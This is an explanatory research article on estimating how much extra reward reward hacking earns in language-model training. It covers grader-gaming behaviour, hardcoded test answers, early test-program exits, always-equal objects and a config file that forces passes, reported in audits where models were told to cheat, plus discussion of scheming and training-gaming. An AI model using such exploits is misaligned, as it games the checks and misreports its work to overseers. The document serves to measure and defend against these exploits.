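# Measuring how much extra reward exploitation earns in real training runs

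## How training rewards are given and how they can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes slightly so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Reinforcement learning then shapes how the model uses that knowledge in tasks such as writing software, solving mathematics problems and answering questions.

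The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model may find behavior that scores well without doing the task. Training then strengthens that behavior too. Researchers call this reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. It is well established that this happens, but it is harder to measure how much extra reward it brings a model during training.

### From task to update

The basic unit of training is the environment, which consists of a task, its tools and files, and a grader. In one attempt at the task, called an episode, the model reads the task, writes text, and may edit files and run commands. When the model stops, the grader assigns a reward. The grader may be a test suite (short programs that check the model's program), a script that compares an answer with a known solution, a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer), or another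 language model with a marking scheme. Some rewards combine several of these. For example, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, describes a simplified coding run in which the reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

After the episode, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the steps it took in well-rewarded episodes become more probable in similar situations. Many algorithms have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average, so an attempt is reinforced when it scores better than the model usually does on that task. The developer's intention affects this calculation only through the reward. If some internal routine led to actions that scored well, it gains influence over later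 behavior, whether or not the developer would have approved of it.

### One coding task, four attempts

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The grader runs three tests: [3, 1, 2] should return 2, [5] should return 5, and [4, 1, 3, 2] should return 2.5. The reward is 1 if the test program finishes without reporting an error, and 0 otherwise.

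A model that sorts the list and handles both odd and even lengths earns 1. If it doesn't handle even lengths, it returns 3 for the last case and earns 0. Both are sincere attempts, but the second fails because of a bug.

There are other ways to earn the 1, the crudest of which is to recognize the three test lists and return the expected answers. The marking scheme in *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 collection of gameable tasks by Taylor and colleagues, counts hardcoding the tests as a hack, along with any other way of passing them without solving the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehavior does to a model's character, applies the same rule.

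*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes some less obvious tricks. A solution can begin with `os._exit(0)`, which immediately ends the test program with the exit code that conventionally means "no errors". A grader that checks only the exit code then records a pass, even though no test has run. The function can also return an object designed to count as equal to anything, so every comparison with an expected answer succeeds.

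| What the model submits | Does it compute medians? | What happens in the tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list, handles odd and even lengths | Yes | All three pass | 1 |
| Sorts the list, forgets even lengths | No | One fails | 0 |
| Looks up the three expected answers | No | All three pass | 1 |
| Ends the test program at once | No | None runs | 1 |

The correct program, the lookup table and the early exit all earn a reward of 1, so the update reinforces them equally. The buggy program becomes less likely relative to all three, even though it is much closer to what the developer wanted than either exploit.

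If the test lists all had odd lengths, the buggy program would earn 1 as well. That reward would be undeserved, but the episode would still count as a sincere attempt because the model was trying to do the task. A test can also be wrong. If the last one expected 2 instead of 2.5, a correct program would earn 0, and a model could earn the reward only by writing code that contradicts the task description. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a model motivated to pass correct tests will therefore score below one that also passes the erroneous ones. Developers can tell a model what to do in such cases. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reproduces instructions from two coding benchmarks that tell the model to stop if a test conflicts with the function's documented behavior, and not to change the code just to pass the test. If the grader in a training run still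 rewarded passing, a model that followed these instructions would give up reward.

Outside programming, an exploit can look much less like cheating. A reward model may score flattery too highly, or reward a particular word more than anyone intended. The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* gives "genuinely" as an example of such a word.

### Acts, habits and motives

An exploit is an act in a particular episode, and in principle someone can point to the line of code or the sentence that carried it out. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish this act from a habit of exploiting or a motive for it.

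A habit is a tendency that shows up across many tasks, including tasks where no reward is at stake. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so it treats cheating there as evidence of what a model learned in training. *confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts the distinction but questions the inference. A model can cheat more after training on documents that merely describe reward hacking, or after training in which every reward correctly reflects the outcome. One speculation is that well-designed rewards teach a model persistence, which turns into cheating when a task is too hard for it. Conversely, learning to flatter a grader does not necessarily make a model cheat on coding tasks. A habit can be confined to one kind of work. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model,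 studied by Anthropic researchers, that exploited graders in coding but behaved as intended in conversation.

The motive is called training-gaming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long analysis of whether advanced AI might feign good behavior during training, sets two conditions for it. The model must understand the process that trains it, and it must explicitly aim at some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer may want good reviews for their own sake or for the raise that follows, and a model may likewise value reward in itself or as a means to something else. Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for a model that seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. OpenAI uses a related term, reward-seeking, for a model that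 represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values reward as an end or as a means.

A single episode doesn't reveal what motivated a model's behavior. The lookup table for medians might come from a model that reasoned about its grader, or from a routine that earlier updates strengthened, such as "when the expected answers are visible, return them". A training-gamer facing a grader it cannot exploit will write a correct median function, because nothing else earns reward. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different behavior in use, depending on what motivated it.

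### Why the size of the advantage matters

One of Carlsmith's arguments for expecting schemers is based on reward. Suppose that by the time a model understands it is in training, its goals are roughly what the developer intended but don't exactly match what the grader rewards. The model then earns less reward than it could. It already knows enough to earn the rest, so a change in its goals could be enough, and training favors changes that raise reward.

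A very wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to get top scores in training, because a model with almost any long-term goal might conclude that scoring well now protects its influence later. The goals that produce top scores without this reasoning are fewer and more specific. The easiest change for training to make may therefore be one that turns the model into a schemer. Carlsmith compares this to having ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of someone's house, where the nearest is probably Chinese.

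The argument requires that a model doing only the intended work leaves some reward uncollected. If the grader rewards only the intended work, a model that wants to do that work can score as high as any training-gamer of equal ability. Carlsmith's definitions allow for this, since a "training saint", his term for a model that directly pursues whatever training rewards, also gets the top score. But if the grader is flawed, disobeying an instruction can earn more reward than following it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that this creates selection pressure against the motives the developer intended. The strength of that pressure depends partly on how much more reward a model can earn by disobeying.

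Carlsmith himself raises doubts about the argument. Training moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and it is unclear whether a partial scheme earns any reward. Earlier training will also have left the model's goals close to the intended ones. If the model has learned to collect round gold objects when the task was to collect gold coins, correcting that goal may be a smaller change than giving it goals about the distant future.

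The most important reply, for anyone trying to measure the advantage, is that other pressures may outweigh a small one. A schemer has to do extra thinking to work out that reward serves its aims and to keep checking whether to stop cooperating. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that just deciding to seek reward takes at least ten of the 10,000 or so sequential steps a network can perform on an input, or around 0.1% of its computation. The checking would add to that. A schemer might also have a simpler goal, which would save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters. He thinks the extra computation outweighs this saving, but that both could easily be negligible compared with noise. Neither figure is in units of reward, so they can't be compared directly with an advantage from exploits. Still, a large and steady advantage would plausibly outweigh such small effects, while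 if the advantage were near zero, these effects or chance would decide the outcome. The extra computation is also mainly needed by schemers, because a model that wants reward for its own sake has less to work out.

How much a small difference in reward matters depends on what Carlsmith calls slack. A model that passes up reward soon changes in training with little slack, but it can last when there is a lot. Carlsmith contrasts a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits slip with a relaxed one where employees only need to make some money sometimes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as closer to the relaxed firm, at least for present systems, because how well a motive scores is crucial but does not override everything else. Many current models probably finish training without some exploits that would have earned reward, because they never tried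 them and an update can only strengthen what the model has actually done.

Even a large reward advantage would not settle which motive a model ends up with. The same essay allows that intended motives might survive alongside a few unintended ones that pick up the leftover reward. A model could want to write correct programs, have a narrow habit of matching faulty tests, and earn nearly all the available reward without thinking about its grader. A large advantage is therefore a stronger reason to expect exploits than to expect training-gaming. An advantage near zero would remove most of the force of this argument for schemers, but Carlsmith has others that rest on how many goals lead to scheming rather than on extra reward. His overall gut estimate is a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a model somewhat more capable than humans that pursues goals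 coherently and understands its situation.

Evidence about exploits is often the number or share of episodes that contained one, but an argument about reward needs a different kind of evidence. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It defines hacking as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true reward function, which doesn't involve counting acts.

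As the median task shows, the number of exploits doesn't measure how much extra reward they earn. A model that ends the test program early in 300 of 1,000 episodes gains nothing if it would have solved those tasks anyway, because a correct program also earns 1. A model that does this in only 50 of 1,000 episodes gains 50 points, or 0.05 per episode, if its honest work would have earned 0 on all 50 tasks.

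## The quantity to be estimated

A policy is a model's way of choosing what to do. In a single environment, the extra reward from exploits is the average reward of a policy that exploits the grader minus that of an equally capable sincere policy, which only attempts the task as intended. Both averages are taken over many runs. If sincere attempts pass the median task 70% of the time and ending the test program early always passes, the gap in that environment is 0.30.

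Both averages use the reward that training actually gives, including its flaws. The true quality of the work matters only for deciding which policy counts as sincere. The gap between the averages therefore differs from the "proxy gap" described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which is the divergence between the proxy reward and the true reward. When a model ends the test program early on a task it would have solved anyway, the proxy gap is as wide as it can be, but the model has gained no extra reward.

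### Available and realized gaps

A training run mixes many environments, so the gap for the whole run is an average. Each environment counts in proportion to its share of episodes, because episodes are what the updates are computed from:

gap = sum over environments of (share of episodes) × (average reward when exploiting − average reward when sincere)

Counting environments instead of episodes can mislead. If 100 of 1,000 environments are hackable and each runs three times as often as each of the others, they supply 25% of the episodes, although they are 10% of the environments.

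The available gap is the value of this sum for a policy that looks for exploits and uses them well. It depends on the environments and on how good the model is at both honest work and finding flaws. The realized gap is the reward that the model in training actually earned, minus what it would have earned if it had made a sincere attempt in every episode where it used an exploit. A model that never finds an exploit has a realized gap of zero, however large the available gap is. The realized gap can be negative if the model exploits where honest work would have earned more reward.

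The share of hackable environments and the exploit rate are easier to collect than the gap and easy to mistake for it. The share of hackable environments measures the opportunity for exploits, but not how much reward they earn. The exploit rate doesn't measure that either, as the median task showed. Exploit rates are also hard to compare because some cover all episodes and others only those that passed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns against pooling reward-hacking results into one rate. It recommends that reports state their unit of analysis, what opportunity the model had to inspect the tests, and the rule used to classify something as an exploit.

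### A pass/fail example

The arithmetic is simplest when an attempt earns either 1 or 0. Let h be the share of episodes in hackable environments, p the sincere pass rate in those environments, and q the exploit's success rate there.

A policy that always exploits in hackable environments passes at rate q there instead of p. It attempts tasks honestly everywhere else, so its gain over the whole run is h(q − p). A more selective policy tries the task first and exploits only when it detects that it has failed. It keeps all its honest passes and turns a share q of its failures into passes, which gains h(1 − p)q.

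The values h = 0.10, p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, like the other worked figures below, are illustrative and do not come from a real run. With these values, always exploiting gains 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030, or 30 extra passes in 1,000 episodes. Exploiting only after a known failure gains 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036. The difference of 0.006 comes from tasks that the always-exploit policy could have solved honestly but failed because its exploit didn't work.

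Some models use exploits as a fallback. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but can also edit the files that define the problem and the test. OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheated in this environment after failing to find a correct solution, and cheating made up about 1.2% of its solutions that passed. A model can use exploits this way only if it can tell that it has failed, which is easy when it can run the tests itself and much harder when it submits an answer without any feedback.

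The model also has to recognize which environments are hackable. If the sincere pass rate were 60% in the other environments too, a model that tried the exploit everywhere would pass 9% of episodes, compared with 60% for a model that never tried it.

Suppose the developer catches half of the exploits and scores them zero, so the exploit's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Always exploiting now loses reward, since 0.10 × (0.45 − 0.6) = −0.015. Exploiting only after a failure still gains 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.018. The failed attempt would have earned zero anyway, so getting caught loses no reward, and the gain stays positive as long as any exploits get through.

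To remove that gain without catching everything, a developer has to score a caught exploit below an honest failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a penalty as far below a failure as a pass is above it, equivalent to −1 on this scale. If half of the successful exploits received this penalty, the fallback policy's gains and losses would cancel out. If a caught exploit still earns a positive reward, the fallback policy gains even with perfect detection. Khalifa and colleagues tried deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected exploit. Even the largest deduction leaves a reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for failing, so the fallback policy in the example would still gain 0.009 if every exploit were detected.

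Averages for p and q also don't show whether the exploits work on the tasks that the model fails. If the exploits worked only in environments where the model always succeeds, the available gap would be zero whatever the averages were. If they worked mainly where it fails, the gap would be larger than the formula gives.

### An upper bound on the realized gap

We can put a limit on the realized gap without knowing h, p or q. Let P be the model's pass rate over all episodes, and let u be the fraction of its passes that were unearned, meaning that an exploit produced the pass and the work alone would not have. Unearned passes are then a fraction uP of all episodes.

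The model earned 1 in each of those episodes, and a sincere attempt would have earned at least 0, so the exploit gained at most 1. Exploits that failed gained nothing and may have prevented a pass that a sincere attempt would have earned. Episodes without an exploit add nothing to the gap. The realized gap is therefore at most uP.

It is smaller if sincere attempts would sometimes have succeeded. If sincere attempts would have passed in a share s of the episodes with unearned passes, those episodes contribute uP(1 − s), before subtracting the honest passes lost to failed exploits. The table shows this calculation for the earlier example, with a sincere pass rate of 0.6 in every environment.

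| Policy | Episodes with an exploit | Pass rate P | Unearned passes uP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0% | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Always exploits where possible | 10% | 0.630 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Exploits after a known failure | 4% | 0.636 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Always exploits, half caught | 10% | 0.585 | 0.045 | −0.015 |
| Exploits after a known failure, half caught | 4% | 0.618 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

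For the fallback policy, uP equals the gap, because every unearned pass replaces a failure. For the policy that always exploits, uP is three times too large, and once the developer catches half of the exploits, uP is positive while the gap is negative. The exploit rate is an even worse measure of the gap, because the policy that always exploits uses two and a half times as many exploits as the fallback policy but earns less reward.

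The fallback policy also shows why the gap needs its own definition. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if one policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. Always exploiting meets this condition when compared with sincere work, because the pass rate rises from 0.600 to 0.630 while the share of correct solutions falls from 0.600 to 0.540. Exploiting only after a failure raises the pass rate further and has the larger gap, but it doesn't meet the condition because the share of correct solutions stays at 0.600.

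Some episodes contain both an exploit and correct work. In one environment that Li and colleagues used, the model can write its own test function, which the grader runs. Some responses do this but would also have passed the real tests. Removing the exploit from such a response would not change its reward, so the exploit adds nothing to u or to the gap. These cases can be common. Near the end of one set of runs, 84–95% of responses defined their own tests, but only 36–52% passed without solving the problem.

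P is in every training log, but u is not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that u cannot be determined from the training record alone, assuming the record contains no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. The proof compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates and the records look alike. Knowing that some passes are unearned doesn't help identify which ones. A developer who wants to estimate u therefore needs something outside the record, such as a stricter test or a reader who understands the task. Later sections report the published values of u and h.

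### How group comparison magnifies a rare exploit

The gap is an average over episodes, but an update depends on how each attempt compares with others at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used way to make this comparison. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the group of attempts at that task from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The update makes the attempt's steps more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

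If rewards are pass/fail and a share g of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − g)/g) and each failure has an advantage of −√(g/(1 − g)) (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that is too hard for it. Fifteen fail, and one passes by using an exploit. With g = 1/16, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.87, and each failure's is about −0.26. Without the exploit, all 16 rewards and advantages would have been zero, so the exploit is the only behavior the model can learn from this group.

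Suppose the model can usually do the task. Twelve attempts pass sincerely, three fail, and one passes through an exploit. With g = 13/16, the exploit and each sincere pass have an advantage of about 0.48, while each failure has about −2.08. This update mostly pushes the model away from whatever went wrong in the three failures, and it does not favor the exploit over correct work. The exploit still weakens the reinforcement of correct work, because each sincere pass would have had an advantage of about 0.58 if that attempt had failed. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust version of the algorithm, treats this as a structural weakness because an undeserved reward shifts the baseline for the whole group.

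The exploit gets about eight times as much reinforcement on the hard task as on the easier one. Most of that comes from subtracting the mean, which alone gives 0.94 in the hard group and 0.19 in the other, a ratio of five. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the ratio to about eight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized this division because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight as 1/√(g(1 − g)), where g is now the model's underlying pass rate on the task. This weight is 2 for a task that the model passes half the time and grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. Li and colleagues use a standard deviation that divides by 15 instead of 16,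 which gives the lone exploit a slightly lower value, 3.75 instead of 3.87.

The division also removes the scale of the reward. If a grader gave partial credit, and an exploit earned 0.01 while the other fifteen attempts earned nothing, the exploit's advantage would still be about 3.87, ignoring the small constant that many implementations add to the divisor. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes this amplification for agents that almost always fail, where a tiny bonus can account for most of the variation within a group. Training can therefore push strongly toward an exploit even when the gap is negligible.

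If instead 13 of the 16 attempts at the hard task used the exploit and the other three failed, each exploit would have an advantage of only 0.48. But exploits would add about 0.81 to the average reward per episode, because honest attempts at this task get no reward. An exploit therefore adds most to the realized gap once it is common, even though it is reinforced most strongly while it is rare.

Li and colleagues tested whether this pattern matters in practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems and could run a stricter check on only a third of the passing attempts. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first and penalized the exploits they found, exploits nearly disappeared within about ten updates in each of three runs. With the same budget and penalty, checking groups in random order did not stop the exploits. This fits the arithmetic, though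 a single update doesn't determine how a whole run will go. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial exploit rate alone does not determine when exploits take over.

The gap is largest, and training reinforces a rare exploit most strongly, on tasks that the model cannot do. With h = 0.10 and q = 0.9 as before, exploiting after a failure gains 0.090 if the model never solves the hackable tasks honestly, but only 0.0045 if it solves 95% of them. At 95%, always exploiting would lose reward. A developer who replaces easy tasks with harder ones can therefore widen the available gap without making any grader worse.

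### What "sincere" leaves open

The definition compares a model with a sincere counterpart of equal ability, but no such counterpart exists. One substitute is the same model at the same point in training, somehow made to attempt every task honestly. This comparison is suitable for estimating how strongly the next update favors exploits. Another substitute is a model from a separate run with repaired graders, which is suitable for estimating what difference exploits made over the whole run.

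These can give different results because exploiting changes what a model can do. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as they learned to exploit the test. If this lowered p from 0.6 to 0.3 in the worked example, the gain from exploiting after a failure would rise from 0.036 to 0.063, even with the same graders. The bound uP doesn't apply to a comparison between separate runs, because the two models could differ on any task, including those where neither used an exploit.

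Holding ability equal also doesn't specify how much effort each policy makes. A sincere policy that may retry ten times will pass more often than one that gets a single try, and looking for a flaw in the grader takes time away from the task. The exploit's success rate q also depends on the search, and is zero for a flaw that the model has not found. Any figure for the available gap therefore holds only for a particular search method and budget.

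Finally, the estimate requires deciding which attempts were sincere. Khalifa and colleagues point out that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show that a solution is an exploit, because an ordinary bug can have the same result. For standard programming problems, they had a language model judge whether each solution was cheating, and the model's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

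Faulty tests, like the one that expected a median of 2 instead of 2.5, are harder to classify. One developer might call matching them an exploit, and another might say the model reasonably took the tests as the specification. If such tests appear in 2% of episodes and the model always matches them, counting this as sincere adds nothing to the gap, while counting it as an exploit adds 0.02, more than half of the 0.036 in the worked example.

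## Searching environments for exploits before training

A developer can search an environment for exploits before training a model on it. In such an audit, an attacking model receives a task and instructions to pass the grader without doing the work. The grader scores each submission, and a further check separates exploits from legitimate solutions, because attackers sometimes solve the task properly despite their instructions. An environment counts as hackable if at least one pass is an exploit.

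The share of hackable environments is an estimate of h in the earlier formulas if every environment supplies the same number of episodes. The attacker's success rate per attempt is a rough estimate of q. Estimating p, the sincere pass rate, requires separate runs in which a model attempts the same tasks honestly.

Most published audits cover public benchmarks and open training sets, but developers also search their private environments. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that the developers of MiMo-V2.6, a language model, use a dedicated agent to try known exploits on their training environments and search for new exploits. A later section covers Anthropic's review of its production environments.

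### Comparing passes with the reference solution

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model receives a report, called an issue, and submits a patch, which the project's tests grade. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one because its reference solution failed in the test setup. The remaining 49 come from only two projects, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django.

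The first attacker was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It was given the issue, the tests a patch had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with a warning not to submit that fix. It could propose up to three patches per task, and the whole attack cost $1.43 in model fees. Rajan ran 127 patches, and 25 of them passed, covering 14 tasks.

Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference solution. On three tasks, every passing patch matched the reference apart from trivial formatting differences. For the other 11 tasks, another model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Running the scripts on both the patches and the reference solutions showed that 18 of the 20 remaining patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. All 11 tasks had at least one such patch, so 22.4% of the 49 tasks were hackable, compared with 28.6% if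 every task with a passing patch had been counted.

Some of the exploits were blatant. One Django patch ignored the data it received and always returned "memoryview", the text the test expected. An Astropy patch checked which functions were running and changed its behavior only inside two named tests. Other patches were closer to incomplete fixes. One handled the version number mentioned in the issue, "1.14dev", but still crashed on "1.14rc1", a mistake that could easily happen in a sincere attempt. Counting only patches that looked like hacks to a reader leaves 8 tasks, or 16.3%.

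A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, since a bug can have more than one valid fix. Rajan therefore also gives a stricter count that includes only differences on inputs the issue describes. By that count, 4 tasks (8.2%) were hackable.

Comparing passing patches with the reference solution matters even more when the attacker hasn't seen that solution. Rajan ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the 30-line excerpt and three times without it. Without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) with it. When the correct fix is a line or two long, it is often also the shortest way to pass the tests, and the attacker named one of its supposed exploits "minimal true fix". It may also have memorized some fixes, because SWE-bench Verified is public. A model in training doesn't normally see the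 reference either, so an audit that reproduces this condition will overcount exploits the most if it treats every pass as one.

### How the rate depends on the attacker

The table shows how much the result for the same 49 tasks changes with the attacker and the standard of proof. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Tasks with a pass that differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input in the issue |
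|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

With the same prompt and tests, the stronger attacker found exploits in more than twice as many tasks. Its three runs found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but not always the same ones. Together they covered 35 of the 49 tasks, so repeated runs of the same model were still finding new exploits. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and its budget as well as the tests. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the attack.

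It is unclear which attacker best represents a model in training. The version without the reference is closer in that respect, but it still saw the tests, which many training environments hide, and it was explicitly told to cheat. However, it could propose only three patches per task in each run, while a model in training may attempt the same task many times and learns from each reward.

The rate also depends on the type of attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that looks for weaknesses in the whole evaluation setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line configuration file that the test program loads automatically changes every test result to a pass. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

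Published hackability rates for SWE-bench Verified range from 8% to almost 100%. The high figure comes from a flaw in the grading setup that all the tasks share, while Rajan's attacks mostly exploited gaps in individual tests. A developer who trains on the same tasks with a different grading setup might avoid the shared flaw and still have all the weak tests.

Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a set of software environments built for training. In 16 of 20 sampled tasks, the reference solution passed and at least one of the attacker's patches could run. Sonnet 4 passed the tests in four of these. In two of the four, the attacker's descriptions of its patches matched the correct fix, but Rajan had not saved the full files and could not compare the patches with it. The result is therefore 2 to 4 hackable tasks out of 16. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to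 50%.

Newer benchmarks vary a lot in how many of their tasks can be exploited. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. It found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing that benchmark. In another 35 tasks, patches passed the tests, but Rajan's checks could not determine whether they were exploits. The same method found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another software benchmark, and in 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work on a computer's command line.

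Attacking agents can also miss flaws that are easy to find in other ways. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan damaged the reference solution's output in known ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and submitted the results to each task's grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output. One gave full reward even when all the locations the task asked for were replaced with invalid values. An attacking agent with up to an hour per task had attempted four of the five tasks with these graders and scored zero on each.

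### Terminal tasks and model judges

Comparing behavior with a reference works well for patches. It works less well for tasks such as configuring a server, where many approaches are correct and the result is the state of a whole machine. Audits of such tasks usually have another model read the transcript and judge whether the attacker cheated.

The largest of these audits, described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to pass the tasks without doing the work and without seeing the grader's code. The paper reports exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, it reports them in 47 of 89 tasks.

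One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An attacker replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answers. Another task required a program that diagnoses failing disks from raw data. The attacker's program searched the file names for words like "failing" and did not use the data.

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers report different numbers of hackable tasks for what appears to be the same collection of 3,632 exploit transcripts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331, including 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323, including 13 of the 89. The second paper gives the total number of tasks as 1,968, but this counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two benchmarks.

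Neither paper explains the discrepancy between 323 and 409 hackable tasks. Both attribute 238 of the tasks to SETA, an automatically generated collection, so the whole difference lies in the other benchmarks. On these counts, the overall rate is between 17% and 22%, but the rate for Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be 15% or 53%.

The judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing transcripts as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 48% of its passes, despite its instructions, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no mistakes. Even if those 49 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The check also could not reveal exploits that the judge had classified as legitimate.

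### What repair achieves

Finding an exploit lets a developer repair the grader, but model judges are much less reliable at deciding whether a repair works. In Rajan's repair experiment, a model wrote new tests to reject the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work. Typical causes were wrong imports and checks that required the opposite of the documented behavior.

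A judge then read the tests and decided whether each would block its target exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Removing tests that failed on the reference helped, but 16 of the 42 remaining verdicts that Rajan could check (38%) were still wrong because the exploit also passed the new test. In the run without this filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had working repairs, but only one did.

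These checks overturned a result in the first version of Rajan's paper, which reported repairs for 9 of 11 tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, still repeats that figure. The method worked much better when Rajan later kept only repairs that passed both checks. For all 23 hackable tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and all 9 in DeepSWE, it produced tests that the reference solution passed and the exploit failed.

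Wang and colleagues patched their benchmarks once and then attacked them again. The original exploits mostly stopped working, but the attacker found new ones, and the hack rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repairs failed most often where the attacker and the grader shared an environment, because the attacker could still tamper with the grading.

Zeng and colleagues address both problems with a hacker-fixer loop. They first move grading to a separate container and copy over only the files the grader needs. An attacking model then reads the grader's code and looks for an exploit, and a fixing model proposes a repair. They accept the repair only if known good solutions still pass, a fresh model can still solve the task, and a reviewing model finds that the repair preserves the task. The attacking model then looks for exploits in the repaired version, and the loop repeats for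 up to 15 rounds.

The attacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model. Stronger models then tested the result on 102 terminal tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate grading only | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
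| Attack with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and had little effect on honest work. They were much less effective against an attacker that could read the grader's code. That attacker still found an exploit within three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks. A model in training usually can't read the code, but its rewards gradually reveal something about what the grader checks. Results for attackers that know nothing about the grader may therefore overstate how well the repairs would work in a long training run.

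Without the checks on each repair, honest success fell to 71.2%. The earlier loop by Zhong and colleagues failed more severely on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips. The loop tested repairs against only one reference solution. The final grader stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution, because the repairs had blocked a standard method that the reference didn't use. The researchers had to relax two defenses to make the tasks solvable again.

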